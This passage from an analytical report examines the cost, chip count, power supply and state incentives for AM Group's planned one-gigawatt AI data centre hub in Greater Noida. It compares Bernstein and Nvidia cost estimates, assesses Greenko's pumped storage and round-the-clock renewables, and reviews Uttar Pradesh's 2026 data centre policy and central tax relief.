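Other high estimates are weaker support than they seem. Mujtaba's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that Young Liu, the chairman of the manufacturer Foxconn, also put the cost at up to $47 billion per gigawatt. He used the same rack count (3,557) and rack price as Bernstein, so he was probably repeating its estimate. Nvidia put the cost at $50 billion to $60 billion in its 2026 keynote in Taipei, rising soon to between $80 billion and $100 billion, according to a transcript in CEOInterviews'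 *William Dally on AI infrastructure investment*. Nvidia knows its own prices, but it has an interest in getting customers and investors used to large budgets.

Bernstein's gigawatt for Vera Rubin is total site power, of which the racks use 78 per cent. If AM Group means a gigawatt of IT load, the site could hold up to about 4,500 racks, which would cost $41 billion, excluding land and construction.

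The $25 billion may cover the computers and almost nothing else. At Bernstein's 2025 price, a Blackwell GPU with its share of the server cost about $47,000, so 500,000 of them would have cost $23.6 billion. McKinsey's figure for computing hardware is also about $25 billion per gigawatt. This is only an inference from the arithmetic, but it would explain why both the power and the price seem to fit Blackwell GPUs. Yotta (2026), an Indian data centre company, was already budgeting much more per chip. It expected to spend over $2 billion on a project with 20,736 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, or about $96,000 for each. Most of them were planned for Greater Noida, close to AM Green's site.

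### Later figures of $67 million and $7 million per megawatt

The Uttar Pradesh memorandum implies a cost of about ₹220 crore, or $25 million, per megawatt. Two later announcements imply very different costs. In October AM Intelligence said that it would add 300 MW for more than $20 billion, or at least $67 million per megawatt. In August the government of Andhra Pradesh approved a 512 MW data centre by AM AI Factory in Visakhapatnam for ₹31,387 crore, according to Business Standard's *Andhra approves ₹31,387-crore green AI data centre project in Visakhapatnam* (2026). That is about ₹61 crore, or $7 million, per megawatt.

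The table shows what a gigawatt would cost and how many chips it would hold at each rate. The AM Intelligence figures assume that later capacity will hold as many GPUs per megawatt as the orders already announced.

| Basis | Cost per MW | Cost of 1 GW | GPUs in 1 GW | Cost per GPU, site included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uttar Pradesh memorandum | $25 million | $25 billion | 500,000 | $50,000 |
| Bernstein, Blackwell, 2025 | $35 million | $35 billion | 427,000 | $82,000 |
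| Bernstein, Vera Rubin, 2026 | $47 million | $47 billion | 256,000 | $185,000 |
| AM Intelligence, August 2026 | over $40 million | over $40 billion | 300,000 | over $133,000 |
| AM Intelligence, October 2026 | over $67 million | over $67 billion | 290,000 | over $230,000 |
| Visakhapatnam approval | $7 million (₹61 crore) | $7 billion (₹61,300 crore) | not stated | not stated |

The Visakhapatnam figure almost certainly leaves out most or all of the chips, which Business Standard's report does not mention. At AM Intelligence's density, a megawatt holds 290 Rubin GPUs. At $55,000 each, they would cost $16 million, more than twice the approved investment of about $7 million per megawatt. That $7 million is a plausible, if low, price for an Indian building with its electrical and cooling plant. Google's planned gigawatt in the same state comes to about $9.7 million per megawatt on PropNewsTime's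 figures, so that sum probably leaves out most of the computing equipment too.

A developer that acts as a landlord normally leaves the chips out of its investment figure. It builds the shell, brings in the power and installs the cooling, and its tenants buy their own computers. A company that rents out computing has to buy the chips itself or find someone to finance them, so its investment per megawatt is several times higher. AM Intelligence's October figure seems to include the chips, since the company had been ordering GPUs in its own name.

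AM Group's budget of $25 million per megawatt is too high for a data centre building without computing equipment, but too low for a fully equipped one. If the group could build in Greater Noida at the Visakhapatnam rate, it would spend about $7 billion on the site and have $18 billion left. At Bernstein's prices, that would buy about 1,980 Vera Rubin racks, or 142,000 GPUs, which is roughly half of what a gigawatt could hold at AM Intelligence's density. Customers could supply the other half. This arrangement would make sense commercially, but it is hard to reconcile with the February statement, in which AM Group says it will own every layer and ties the $25 billion to deploying about 500,000 chips.

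The two-thirds rise in AM Intelligence's own cost per megawatt in under six weeks is harder to explain. In August the company gave a cost of more than $8 billion for its first 200 MW. The Taipei Times (2026) gave the same $8 billion for a full gigawatt, but $8 million per megawatt would not even cover the GPUs in the first order. The company's version is therefore the credible one, and its cost per megawatt did rise from $40 million to $67 million.

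Higher prices may explain part of the difference between the August and October figures. By November, rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing for its next financial year, according to Shilov. The 300 MW is also due within 15 months of October, late enough for some of it to use a newer, more expensive generation than Vera Rubin. Or the October figure may include buildings or power supply that the August one left out. AM Intelligence said "more than" both times, so neither figure is exact.

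These rates matter most for the first 350 MW, which AM Group has promised by 2028. That capacity would cost $8.75 billion at the memorandum's average rate, about $17 billion at Bernstein's Vera Rubin rate, and about $23 billion, nearly the whole budget for the gigawatt, at AM Intelligence's October rate. If AM Group spends at the rate its founders' other company now expects, $25 billion will pay for about 375 MW.

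### How fast the chips age

Buildings and substations last for decades, but companies usually write off servers and network equipment over four to six years. How long this equipment lasts has a large effect on the yearly cost. Epoch AI modelled a typical American data centre with a gigawatt of IT load and Blackwell systems, and estimated its total cost at $8.5 billion a year, including the cost of capital. That figure rises to about $13 billion if the computers last only three years and falls to about $7 billion if they last seven.

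Electricity matters much less. It would cost about $0.6 billion a year under the model's assumptions of 8.34 cents a kilowatt-hour, average use of 71 per cent of capacity, and 14 per cent extra for cooling and losses. Bernstein estimated $1.3 billion because it assumed 15 cents and constant full use, but it put depreciation at $7.9 billion a year. On Bernstein's figures, free electricity would cut the combined cost by about 14 per cent. A competitor could match that saving by getting better prices from Nvidia or keeping its chips in use for an extra year.

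Chips lose value mainly because newer ones produce more for the same power. Nvidia says that Vera Rubin delivers up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200, a best case that the company measured on one model with long requests. Bernstein compared raw computing speed and found a gain of about 2.1 times per gigawatt and 1.8 times per dollar. Even the smaller gain would let a competitor with new machines charge less than anyone selling tokens from older ones and still make money.

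That pressure is weaker while computing is scarce. Bernstein expects operators to keep old GPUs running as long as they can and to put new ones in new buildings. But it says operators who cannot get more power or space may have to remove working chips to make room for better ones. AM Group would be in that position once it had filled its gigawatt in Greater Noida.

Any chip count made in 2026 is a guess, because the data centre is not due to be completed until 2030. The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia*, from March 2026, shows that Nvidia's public plans ran only to 2028, with Rubin Ultra in 2027 and a generation called Feynman the year after. Nvidia had not announced the chips that AM Group would install in 2029 and 2030, so nobody outside Nvidia could know their power or price.

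The trend so far is towards fewer, larger chips. A Rubin Ultra rack is due to draw 600 kW and hold 144 GPUs, or 4.2 kW per GPU, compared with 1.7 kW for Blackwell and up to 3.2 kW for Vera Rubin. If the first 350 MW in Greater Noida uses Vera Rubin at AM Intelligence's density, it will hold about 101,500 GPUs. To reach 500,000 in total, AM Group would then have to fit 398,500 into the remaining 650 MW, at 1.6 kW each, which would require chips that use about half as much power as the ones its founders are buying now.

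Having fewer than 500,000 chips would not make the hub a weaker computer. On Bernstein's figures, a gigawatt of computing with 256,000 Rubin GPUs does about twice the work of a gigawatt of Blackwell GPUs, even though the Blackwell system would contain far more chips. Power capacity is therefore a firmer measure of the project than chip count, and the one AM Group can plan for now.

The buildings have to suit chips that do not yet exist. A room designed for 120 kW racks may not have the cables, pipes or floor strength for 600 kW racks. DatacenterDynamics reported that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told customers in March 2025 to plan land and power two to three years ahead. On that schedule, AM Group would have to settle the building designs in 2027 or 2028 for capacity that opens in 2030.

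The first phases would be two years old when AM Group finishes the hub in 2030. If their chips last four years, the company will have to start replacing them in 2032. The $25 billion does not include those replacements, even if it were enough to fill the site once.

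## Supplying carbon-free electricity at every hour

AM Group promised in January to run the hub on "24/7 carbon-free energy" from wind, solar and pumped storage, as Dey reported in *AM Group Signs MoU with UP Govt* (2026). In February it said this power would be "firm and on demand" and cost "significantly below global rates".

A load of 1 GW, constant day and night, uses 24 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a day. For the finished hub, 1 GW is a reasonable estimate of the average load. With cooling and losses, the site could draw 1.3 GW at its peak, but it would average about 0.9 GW at the 71 per cent average use that Epoch AI assumed.

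### Matching by the year and by the hour

Most companies that say they run on renewable power buy as much clean electricity over a year as they use, regardless of when it was generated. By this method, solar panels alone could cover a constant gigawatt of demand without storage. A solar plant in Tamil Nadu produced 25.5 per cent of its theoretical maximum output in the year to March 2025, according to *Kas On Site Power Solutions LLP* (2026) by the credit rating agency CareEdge Ratings. At that rate, 3.9 GW of panels would generate as much electricity in a year as the data centre uses.

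The panels would generate nearly all of this electricity in about nine hours of the day. In the other fifteen, the data centre would take 15 GWh from the grid, where coal plants supply most of the power at night. Its electricity would therefore be only 38 per cent renewable when matched hour by hour, compared with 100 per cent when matched over a year. In a filing to the United Nations carbon-credit scheme, Greenko (2024) used an average of 0.658 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour for the Indian grid. At that rate, the night-time supply would emit about 3.6 million tonnes a year. Annual matching would still reduce emissions, because the surplus solar power at midday would displace some coal elsewhere.

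Hourly matching means covering each hour's electricity use with carbon-free power generated, or discharged from storage, in that same hour. This is what "24/7" normally means, and it is much harder and more expensive. AM Group has not said how it would measure its supply, who would check it, or whether the supply would be carbon-free in every hour or nearly every hour.

### Pumped storage at Pinnapuram

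Greenko's one working example is at Pinnapuram in Andhra Pradesh. The company built two artificial reservoirs at different heights, away from any river, and filled them once from an irrigation reservoir. Each holds about 37 million cubic metres of usable water. The plant generates with a height difference of about 122 metres, according to Greenko's filing.

The same eight machines pump the water up and, running in reverse as turbines, generate up to 1,680 MW when it falls back.

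The 37 million cubic metres of water in the upper reservoir release about 12.3 GWh when they fall 122 metres. Friction and turbine losses take roughly 8 per cent, which leaves the 11.25 GWh of storage reported in *Addressing Intermittency* by Aggarwal (2025), a Greenko vice-president. At full power the reservoir lasts 6.7 hours, and pumping the water back takes 7.7 hours.

Pumping also loses energy. *Madhya Pradesh's ₹11,500 Crore Gandhi Sagar Pumped Hydro Project* (Sharma, 2026) reports a round-trip efficiency of about 80 per cent for Gandhi Sagar, a Greenko plant with almost the same drop as Pinnapuram. At that efficiency, Pinnapuram's pumps would use about 14 GWh to give back 11.25 GWh. A pumped storage plant is therefore a net consumer of electricity, and its output is only as clean as the power that runs its pumps.

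Storage is limited both by how fast it can deliver power and by how much energy it holds. Pinnapuram could easily supply a constant gigawatt, but it would run out after about eleven hours, well short of a fifteen-hour night. Greenko designed it to sell power between 7 p.m. and midnight, when Indian demand peaks.

The Central Electricity Authority (CEA), the government's technical body for power, lists the plant as fully in operation. CEA's *Status of Pumped Storage Development in India* (2026) dates the first five machines to June 2025, two smaller ones to August and the last to October. Yet in December 2025 Greenko was still waiting for approvals for 480 MW, according to CareEdge Ratings' *Greenko Energies Private Limited* (2025). The last three machines total exactly 480 MW, so they had probably passed technical tests but could not yet operate commercially. The Telugu daily Andhra Jyothy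 reported on 1 December 2026 that the plant was producing 10 to 11 GWh a day, nearly one full discharge.

The same newspaper says that Pinnapuram takes no power from the grid for pumping. However, Greenko's own filing puts the non-renewable share of the pumping power at under 5 per cent in one place and uses 15 per cent in its emissions calculation. At the higher figure, the electricity a data centre drew from Pinnapuram at night would not be carbon-free.

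Getting enough solar and wind power beside the reservoirs has been part of the difficulty. The finished complex is to have 4 GW of solar and 1 GW of wind, according to Construction World's *Greenko Launches $4.2 Bn Renewable Energy and Storage Project in AP*. In August 2025, Aggarwal mentioned only 1.5 GW of solar. CareEdge found that 2.1 GW of solar was waiting for transmission lines in December 2025.

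### What a constant gigawatt needs

The following calculation uses the Tamil Nadu plant's 25.5 per cent for solar and 80 per cent for the storage. For wind it uses 25 per cent, the top of the range CareEdge gives for Greenko's whole portfolio, about half of which is wind. New turbines on good sites reach perhaps 30 to 35 per cent, which would reduce the wind capacity needed by up to 30 per cent.

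With solar alone, the panels supply the data centre directly for nine hours a day, providing 9 GWh. Storage has to take in 18.75 GWh to deliver the other 15 GWh, so the panels must generate 27.75 GWh a day. One gigawatt of panels produces 6.12 GWh a day (24 × 0.255), so the data centre needs about 4.5 GW of them.

The 15 GWh of storage is a third more than Pinnapuram holds. But the system would need two plants of Pinnapuram's size, because at midday the panels would produce up to 3.5 GW more than the data centre uses, and Pinnapuram's pumps can absorb only about 1.8 GW.

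Wind helps mainly because it also blows at night. Wind farms would need 2 GW of capacity to supply half the load, at a steady 0.5 GW. Solar and storage would then have to cover only the other half, so both could be half the size.

| For a constant 1 GW | Solar alone | Half wind, half solar |
|---|---|---|
| Solar capacity | 4.5 GW | 2.3 GW |
| Wind capacity | none | 2.0 GW |
| Generation on an average day | 27.8 GWh | 25.9 GWh |
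| Storage needed overnight | 15 GWh | 7.5 GWh |
| Shortfall on a cloudy, windless day | 11.1 GWh | 14.1 GWh |
| Extra storage for four such days | 44 GWh | 56 GWh |

The mix needs about 4.3 GW of generating capacity for each gigawatt of steady supply. ICRA, another credit rating agency, describes a real contract with a lower ratio of 3.2, in which 450 MW of plant supplies India's railways with 140 MW round the clock. Better turbines explain some of the difference. Indian round-the-clock contracts also usually let the supplier fall short for part of the year, and the customer makes up the shortfall from the grid.

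### Four bad days in the monsoon

Averages make this kind of system look more reliable than it is. They would not show, for example, four days in which thick cloud halves the solar output and the wind drops to a quarter of its average.

The solar-only system then generates 13.9 GWh a day. The data centre uses 9 GWh of this directly, and the other 4.9 GWh goes into storage, which returns 3.9 GWh. That leaves a daily gap of 11.1 GWh. The mixed system does worse because wind output has fallen by a larger share than solar output. It generates 9.9 GWh a day, with nothing left to store, and falls 14.1 GWh short. Over four days its shortfall reaches about 56 GWh, or five times what Pinnapuram stores when full.

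Refilling that much storage would also take nearly four weeks. The pumps would need 70 GWh, and a mixed system that generates a tenth more than it needs on an average day would have only about 2.6 GWh a day to spare. If a second bad spell came in that time, the reservoirs would be only partly refilled.

Such days are not typical of the monsoon, India's windiest season. If cloud halves the solar output but the wind blows at one and a half times its average, the mixed system just covers the full 24 GWh. Wind farms spread over several states rarely all stop at once. The harder problem may be the months after the monsoon, when the wind is weak for weeks. A developer would have to build more solar for those months than average conditions would require.

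Buying power from the grid, most of it from coal, would be cheaper than building five projects the size of Pinnapuram for a few days a year. AM Group could instead pause some training runs, but this makes little commercial sense because the chips are so expensive. On Bernstein's estimate, a gigawatt of Vera Rubin equipment loses more than $20 million of value a day. A day's electricity from the grid would cost less than $3 million, even at the high price of ₹10 a kilowatt-hour.

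Diesel generators, which most data centres keep for power cuts, are no substitute, because supplying a gigawatt would burn about 6 million litres of diesel a day. Unless AM Group finds another clean source, such as hydropower from a large reservoir, the hub will probably run on carbon-free power in most hours and on ordinary grid power in the rest. It could still be one of the cleaner large data centres in India, but it would not meet a strict definition of "24/7" carbon-free power.

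### What Greenko runs today

AM Group put Greenko's operating platform at 12 GW in February 2026. Greenko's website, in *Making Green Sustainable*, gives 11 GW. Renewable Watch's *Greenko* (2026), which drew on a presentation by a company executive, gives 9.4 GW, made up of 2 GW of hydropower, 3.2 GW of wind and 4.2 GW of solar. Adding Pinnapuram's 1.7 GW of pumped storage, which can supply stored electricity but generates none of its own, brings the total to about 11 GW, the website's figure.

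CareEdge's count for September 2025 is the lowest, at 6.7 GW. It includes the same amount of wind and hydropower as Renewable Watch's count but only 1.5 GW of solar. The 2.1 GW of panels waiting for transmission at Pinnapuram probably account for most of the difference. Both counts seem to include a 1.2 GW hydropower plant in Sikkim that a flood wrecked in October 2023. Greenko was still trying to restore part of it two years later.

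Long-term contracts already cover most of the portfolio, mainly with state electricity distributors, according to CareEdge. At Pinnapuram, Greenko has sold about 1,000 MW of the storage to buyers including the state-owned Solar Energy Corporation of India and the steelmaker ArcelorMittal Nippon Steel, according to Aggarwal. The other 680 MW, or about 4.6 GWh a day, is for short-term sales and the group's own hydrogen and ammonia production.

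The hub would have to compete with those plants. The first ammonia plant, at Kakinada, is due to draw 1,300 MW around the clock. With the half-and-half mix above, it would need nearly 10 GWh of storage a night, twice what Pinnapuram has left. In November 2025, AM Green also signed a memorandum for an aluminium complex that would produce a million tonnes a year. Smelting takes about 14 MWh a tonne, so the complex would add a constant demand of 1.6 GW, more than the data centre.

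In May 2025 the group signed a non-binding memorandum to supply its ammonia business with 4.5 GW of renewable power from Coal India, the state mining company, Renewable Watch reports. The group evidently did not expect Greenko to meet all its power needs.

### What Greenko plans

Greenko wants 50 GW in operation by 2030 and 100 GWh of storage. AM Group wrote in February that Greenko "is building" the 100 GWh, and the website lists 20 GW of storage as under construction, but the government's list is much shorter.

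| Greenko pumped storage plant | State | Capacity | Status in June 2026 | Start, actual or expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinnapuram | Andhra Pradesh | 1,680 MW | Operating | June to October 2025 |
| Gandhi Sagar | Madhya Pradesh | 1,920 MW | Under construction | December 2026 |
| Saundatti | Karnataka | 1,600 MW | Under construction | December 2027 |
| Ukai | Gujarat | 1,600 MW | Survey | 2029–30 |
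| Nayagaon | Maharashtra | 2,000 MW | Survey | 2029–30 |
| AS-01 | Assam | 900 MW | Survey | January 2030 |
| UP01 | Uttar Pradesh | 3,000 MW | Survey | 2030–31 |
| Shahpur | Rajasthan | 1,800 MW | Survey | 2030–31 |
| Sukhpura | Rajasthan | 2,560 MW | Survey | 2032–33 |

By CEA's count, Greenko had 3.5 GW of pumped storage under construction and 11.9 GW under survey. The 3.5 GW was more than a fifth of all the pumped storage India was building at the time, so Greenko is a serious developer. But the projects under survey were at an early stage, and the government had not yet approved their designs.

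Gandhi Sagar is to store 10.3 GWh. If Saundatti can run for about six and a half hours, like Pinnapuram, it will store about 10.4 GWh. The three plants that Greenko has built or started building would then store about 32 GWh in total. Adding every surveyed plant expected to start by March 2031 brings the total to about 92 GWh, which is still below the target and would come after 2030. According to a CEA study reported by PSU Watch, plants of this type typically take three and a half to four years to build, so those still under survey in mid-2026 would be hard to finish by 2030.

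The target has already slipped once. *Greenko Group*, an undated World Economic Forum profile, gives 2027 as the company's date for reaching 100 GWh. The website describes 20 GWh of storage a day as "operational". Pinnapuram alone can't supply that unless it fills and empties almost twice a day, so Greenko may be including Gandhi Sagar, which has not opened yet.

UP01, at Sonbhadra in the far south-east of Uttar Pradesh, would be the most convenient plant for the hub because it is in the same state. It is due at about the time AM Group wants the full gigawatt running, or slightly later. Gandhi Sagar is the better candidate for the first 350 MW. Sharma reported in November that its first two turbines would start in December 2026 and the other seven by June 2027. With the half-and-half mix, a constant load of 350 MW would need about 0.8 GW of solar, 0.7 GW of wind and a quarter of Gandhi Sagar's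 storage. Greenko could supply that by 2028 if it has not promised the plant to others.

Batteries could fill some of the gap, although AM Group mentions only pumped storage. Batteries take 18 to 24 months to install, according to bne IntelliNews' *Renewables to contribute 26% of India's power generation by end-FY2026*, so the company could order them in 2027 and still have them ready when the hub opens.

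The 50 GW target looks less likely than the storage target. Greenko would have to build about 39 GW more than the website's current figure, or nearly 10 GW a year. That is more than a fifth of the 45 GW of renewable capacity that ICRA forecast India would add in the year to March 2027, as reported in Business Standard's *RE bidding activity declines to 14.7 GW in FY26 from 40.6 GW* (2026).

CareEdge estimates the cost of Greenko's seven projects in progress, which total over 15 GW, at about ₹850 billion. At the same rate, 39 GW would cost ₹2.2 trillion, or about $25 billion, as much as AM Group's budget for the data centre. Greenko's debt in March 2025 was already 13.7 times its annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation.

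CareEdge lowered the company's credit rating in December 2025 because of the delays at Pinnapuram and in Sikkim. Fitch did the same and expected committed spending of about $1.2 billion a year, according to BondbloX's *Greenko Downgraded to BB- by Fitch*. BondbloX's *Greenko Downgraded to Ba3 by Moody's* reported that Moody's did not expect revenue from the next pumped storage plant until the financial year ending in March 2028.

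### Getting the power to Uttar Pradesh

Pinnapuram is about 1,400 kilometres south of Greater Noida, but the two sites do not need a dedicated line because India's regional grids operate as a single network. Greenko feeds power in at a 765/400 kV interstate substation near the plant, and the hub would draw the same amount at its own end. Grid operators schedule both sides in 15-minute blocks. If the plant delivers less than scheduled, or the hub draws more, the party responsible pays for the difference.

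The law gives large users "open access", the right to buy from a generator of their choice and pay the grid's owners to carry the power. The hub would need capacity rights on the interstate network as well as the local substation and lines. A steady user pays roughly ₹0.4 to ₹0.5 a kilowatt-hour for interstate transmission, and a few per cent of the power is lost on the way.

India has waived these charges for renewable power to encourage long-distance sales, but it is now withdrawing the waiver in steps. Solar and wind plants that started by June 2025 are exempt for 25 years. Those that start between July 2026 and June 2027 pay half the charge, those that start in the following year pay three-quarters, and any that start later pay in full. New plants built to supply the gigawatt planned for 2030 would mostly pay the full charge.

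Pumped storage gets better terms than solar and wind. Aggarwal gave June 2025 as the deadline for awarding qualifying projects, but the government has since extended it to June 2028. The Ministry of Power still listed a full 25-year waiver among its incentives in July, according to ANI's *India Builds 15,870 MW Pumped Storage for Renewable Energy* (2026). The terms for solar and wind could also ease again. ICRA reported that the renewable energy ministry has proposed waivers to help rescue about 45 GW of projects that won tenders but have no signed buyers.

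Transmission capacity may be a bigger obstacle than the charges. Developers can build solar farms faster than grid companies can build lines to them, as with Greenko's idle panels at Pinnapuram. When lines are full, grid operators order plants to cut output, and their customers have to find replacement power at short notice. Business Standard reported in August that transmission constraints and unsigned contracts had contributed to the slowdown in new renewable tenders.

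A buyer who leaves the local distributor usually owes surcharges that help subsidise other consumers. "Captive" users are exempt from the main surcharge, but they must own at least 26 per cent of the power plant and use at least 51 per cent of its output. Renewable Watch reported that AM Green held 25 per cent of Greenko after buying shares from the Japanese company Orix in July 2025. To qualify as a captive user, the hub would probably have to buy stakes in the companies that own individual plants.

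State regulators can also change the terms after a company has signed its contracts. In Maharashtra, developers challenged a 2025 order in court, partly because it affected existing agreements, and won a stay. After new hearings, the regulator issued another order in March 2026 that restored several of the measures, according to CareEdge Ratings' *Peak Power Costlier Solar Cheaper* (2026). Uttar Pradesh has its own regulator and rules, but a data centre that depends on cheap power for decades would face a similar risk there.

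### Is it "significantly below global rates"?

AM Group has not published a price for the power. Indian tenders give a reasonable idea of what it could be, though prices depend on the type of supply. The state power company NTPC agreed to pay ₹3.35 a kilowatt-hour for 25 years for power from a wind and solar plant, according to ICRA. That plant has 250 MW of solar and 101 MW of wind for a 300 MW contract, so it cannot supply close to 300 MW around the clock. Auctions between 2023 and 2025 for round-the-clock renewable power, or for power that the buyer can call on at set hours, mostly ended at about ₹4 to ₹5 a kilowatt-hour, and the difference is roughly what buyers pay for reliability.

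A calculation from costs gives a similar answer. In the mixed system, plants generate 25.9 GWh for every 24 GWh that reaches the data centre. At ₹3 a unit (one kilowatt-hour), about the price of recent bids for plain solar and wind, the generation costs ₹3.2 per unit delivered. Pumped storage costs about ₹60 million per megawatt to build, according to Construction World's *Rs 5.8 Trillion Needed For 100 GW Pumped Storage By 2036*. If finance and upkeep come to 12 per cent of that a year, storage adds about ₹0.9 per unit, bringing the total to about ₹4.1.

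Greenko's contracts suggest a higher figure. The company that owns Pinnapuram's wind farm sells the farm's output within the group at ₹4.84 for 25 years, according to CareEdge Ratings' *Greenko AP01 IREP Wind Private Limited* (2026). At that wind price, the total rises to about ₹5.1. Transmission charges and losses would add perhaps ₹0.6 where no waiver applies, and backup power for bad weather would add more.

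Excluding backup, firm power would cost the hub about ₹4.1 to ₹5.7 a unit, or 4.7 to 6.5 US cents at ₹88 to the dollar. That is about a fifth to two-fifths below the 8.34 cents that Epoch AI assumed for an American data centre, and further below Bernstein's estimate of 15 cents. The company's claim is fair against those benchmarks, but weaker against places with abundant hydropower or gas, where large users can pay about the same. The price also gives AM Group little advantage over Indian rivals, who can buy round-the-clock power from the same kinds of plant.

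AM Group could undercut those rivals only if Greenko sold to it below the market price. In February Chalamalasetty promised "clean energy we own and operate", but CareEdge puts the founders' stake in Greenko at 25 per cent. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, has 58 per cent, and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority has 15. These two funds would bear most of the cost of any discount to AM Group, the founders' other business, when Greenko needs cash to reduce its debt.

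At a constant load of one gigawatt, each rupee off the price of a kilowatt-hour saves about $100 million a year. Even a generous discount on electricity would be small compared with the cost of the chips.

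## What Uttar Pradesh offers and how its memoranda become projects

The state's standard one-off subsidies for data centres would cover about half a per cent of AM Group's $25 billion. Anything much larger would probably need a custom package approved by the state cabinet, and neither the state nor AM Group had announced one by early December 2026.

### The 2026 policy

When AM Group signed its memorandum in January, Uttar Pradesh was using a data centre policy from 2021, amended in 2022. The Government of Uttar Pradesh's *UP Data Centre Policy 2026* (2026) repealed it on 9 July and runs for five years. Companies that already held a letter of comfort, in which the state approves a project and lists its incentives, can keep their old terms. No such letter for AM Group is on public record, so the new rules would apply to the hub.

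A data centre with a total load of at least 40 MW counts as a "park", and one between 2 and 40 MW as a "unit". The hub would be a park, as would either of its first two phases alone. The company applies through the state's online portal and must disclose every phase it plans. Officials review the application, but the cabinet decides on any project above ₹2 billion. The company has three years from its letter of comfort to start selling services, or five if it commits to 200 MW. It can claim money only once 40 MW is in operation.

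The table applies the rules for parks to the full gigawatt. It uses the illustrative land price of ₹16.4 billion for the 289 acres.

| Incentive | Terms for a park | Rough value to the hub |
|---|---|---|
| Interest subsidy | 60% of interest for seven years, up to ₹500 million, or ₹700 million with bonuses | ₹0.7 billion |
| Land subsidy | 25% of the price in western Uttar Pradesh | ₹4.1 billion |
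| Stamp duty | Full exemption on a lease from a state body | ₹0.8 billion, if the duty is 5% |
| Second grid connection | State refunds the cheaper of two | ₹5 billion, if a connection costs that much |
| State transmission charges | Full waiver for 25 years on power from other states | Nothing, or about ₹2 billion a year |
| Electricity duty | No exemption listed for parks | Nothing |

The one-off items add up to about ₹10.6 billion, or $120 million.

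The limits on the interest subsidy make it almost irrelevant at this scale. If AM Group borrowed 70 per cent of its budget at 10 per cent, it would pay about ₹154 billion a year in interest. A 60 per cent subsidy would cover ₹92 billion of that, but the most the company could claim in a year is ₹140 million. It would reach that limit with a loan of ₹2.3 billion, enough for about three Vera Rubin racks at Bernstein's price.

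That limit already includes two bonuses. One is for parks with at least 700 chips capable of double-precision arithmetic, which scientific computing needs more than AI does. About ten racks of Nvidia GPUs would be enough. The other is for green certification, efficient cooling and renewable power. If the hub got more than 70 per cent of its energy from renewables, its total limit would rise by ₹40 million, enough to buy about eight hours of electricity at ₹5 a unit. The limits apply to each park, so AM Group could in theory divide the gigawatt into 25 parks of 40 MW. Even if the state allowed this, the interest subsidy would be less than 1 per cent of the project's cost.

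The land subsidy is more generous than under the old policy, which capped it at ₹750 million, according to Elets eGov's *UP Data Centre Revolution*. The new policy has no such cap. But the state pays only after the project starts operating, and only for land in use before the policy ends in July 2031. The subsidy therefore does not help AM Group raise money for construction.

The grid refund also has no limit in rupees, and the ₹5 billion in the table is only a guess at the price of a high-voltage connection with a short line. The state will stop paying the refund and waiving transmission charges once eight new parks or 2 GW of new capacity have been built. AM Group's hub would account for half of that capacity, but most of the hub is not due until 2030, so faster competitors could use up the allowance first.

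The transmission waiver could be worth more than all the other incentives combined. A constant load of one gigawatt uses 8.76 billion units of electricity a year, so a state charge of ₹0.25 a unit would cost ₹2.2 billion annually. But the waiver covers only the state's own lines. If the hub connects directly to the interstate network, as AM Group has reason to prefer, there may be no state charge to waive. Clean power from within Uttar Pradesh gets a smaller discount of 75 per cent, which would apply to Greenko's planned UP01 pumped storage plant if the hub used it.

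The hub may have to pay electricity duty. The ten-year exemption appears only in the rules for units, and UPLC, the state electronics corporation that administers the policy, also lists it only for them. If power costs ₹5 per kilowatt-hour, a 5 per cent duty would cost the hub ₹2.2 billion a year. Tenants that took less than 40 MW each might be able to claim the exemption themselves, but the policy is unclear on this.

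Under other terms, state bodies are supposed to bring electricity, water, sewers and roads to a park's boundary, whereas YEIDA's 2024 scheme left those connections to the company. Parks may also sublet space without a transfer charge and apply for a licence to distribute power within the site.

### A custom package for very large projects

For projects above 500 MW, the state may negotiate a separate package with no fixed rates or limits. Officials are to consider how novel the project is, what it would do for the region and how many jobs it would create, and the cabinet has to approve the package. The full hub would qualify but the first 350 MW alone would not, so AM Group has a reason to apply to the state for the whole gigawatt, even though YEIDA's funding test would be easier to pass in stages.

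The state's policy targets more than ₹2 trillion of investment and more than 2 GW of new capacity, or about ₹1 billion per megawatt. AM Group's ₹2.2 trillion plan would exceed the investment target with half the capacity, because its budget includes the chips. The standard incentives were probably written for companies that rent out data centre space, so a project like this might need its own terms.

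Neither Voice&Data nor Rahul M mentioned a concession when they set out the state's case for the hub. The cabinet could have approved one without publicity, but that would be unusual. Banerjee (2026) reported in *UP Cabinet Approves 4 Global Capability Centre Projects Worth ₹1,710 Crore* that the cabinet cleared four corporate technology offices in October, the smallest an ₹840 million investment by MetLife, and that the state was to issue their letters of comfort.

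### Tax relief from the central government

The national budget for 2026–27 may help the hub more than the state's subsidies do, although the tax relief goes to AM Group's potential customers. A foreign company that runs its service on computers in India risks owing Indian tax on part of its global profit, because the authorities may treat the computers as a business presence there. The budget removed that risk for foreign cloud companies until the end of the 2046–47 tax year, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026).

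Suppose an American cloud company rents chips in Greater Noida and sells the computing to a customer in Germany. India would not tax the American company's income from that sale. If the customer were Indian, the sale would have to go through an Indian reseller, which would pay tax on its profit. AM Group would pay ordinary Indian tax on the rent. Under a simplified rule in the budget, an Indian data centre company can declare a profit of 15 per cent on its costs if it belongs to the same group as its foreign customer. AM Group would not qualify when renting to an unrelated company.

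The exemption makes renting capacity to foreign cloud companies more attractive for AM Group, but does not help its plan to sell tokens abroad itself. It is available throughout India, so it gives Greater Noida no advantage over Mumbai or Visakhapatnam.

The law originally required the government to name each eligible foreign company and barred the company from owning or operating any of the physical infrastructure, according to International Tax Review's *Rewiring digital nexus*. Trilegal's *Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026* explained that an amendment dropped the need to name individual companies and data centres and allowed the Indian operator to lease its facility. The president assented to the amendment on 17 August, according to Outlook Business' *Amendment to Taxation Act, Payment and Settlement Systems Act Get President's Assent* (2026). The trade association Nasscom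 welcomed the change in IANS's *Tax Amendment Bill a positive step for data centre ecosystem* (2026).

If the ban on owning infrastructure still applies, a foreign customer that installed its own chips to make up for AM Group's small budget might lose its exemption, which could complicate the group's finances. The customer could perhaps buy the chips through an Indian subsidiary, but its tax arrangement would be more complicated.

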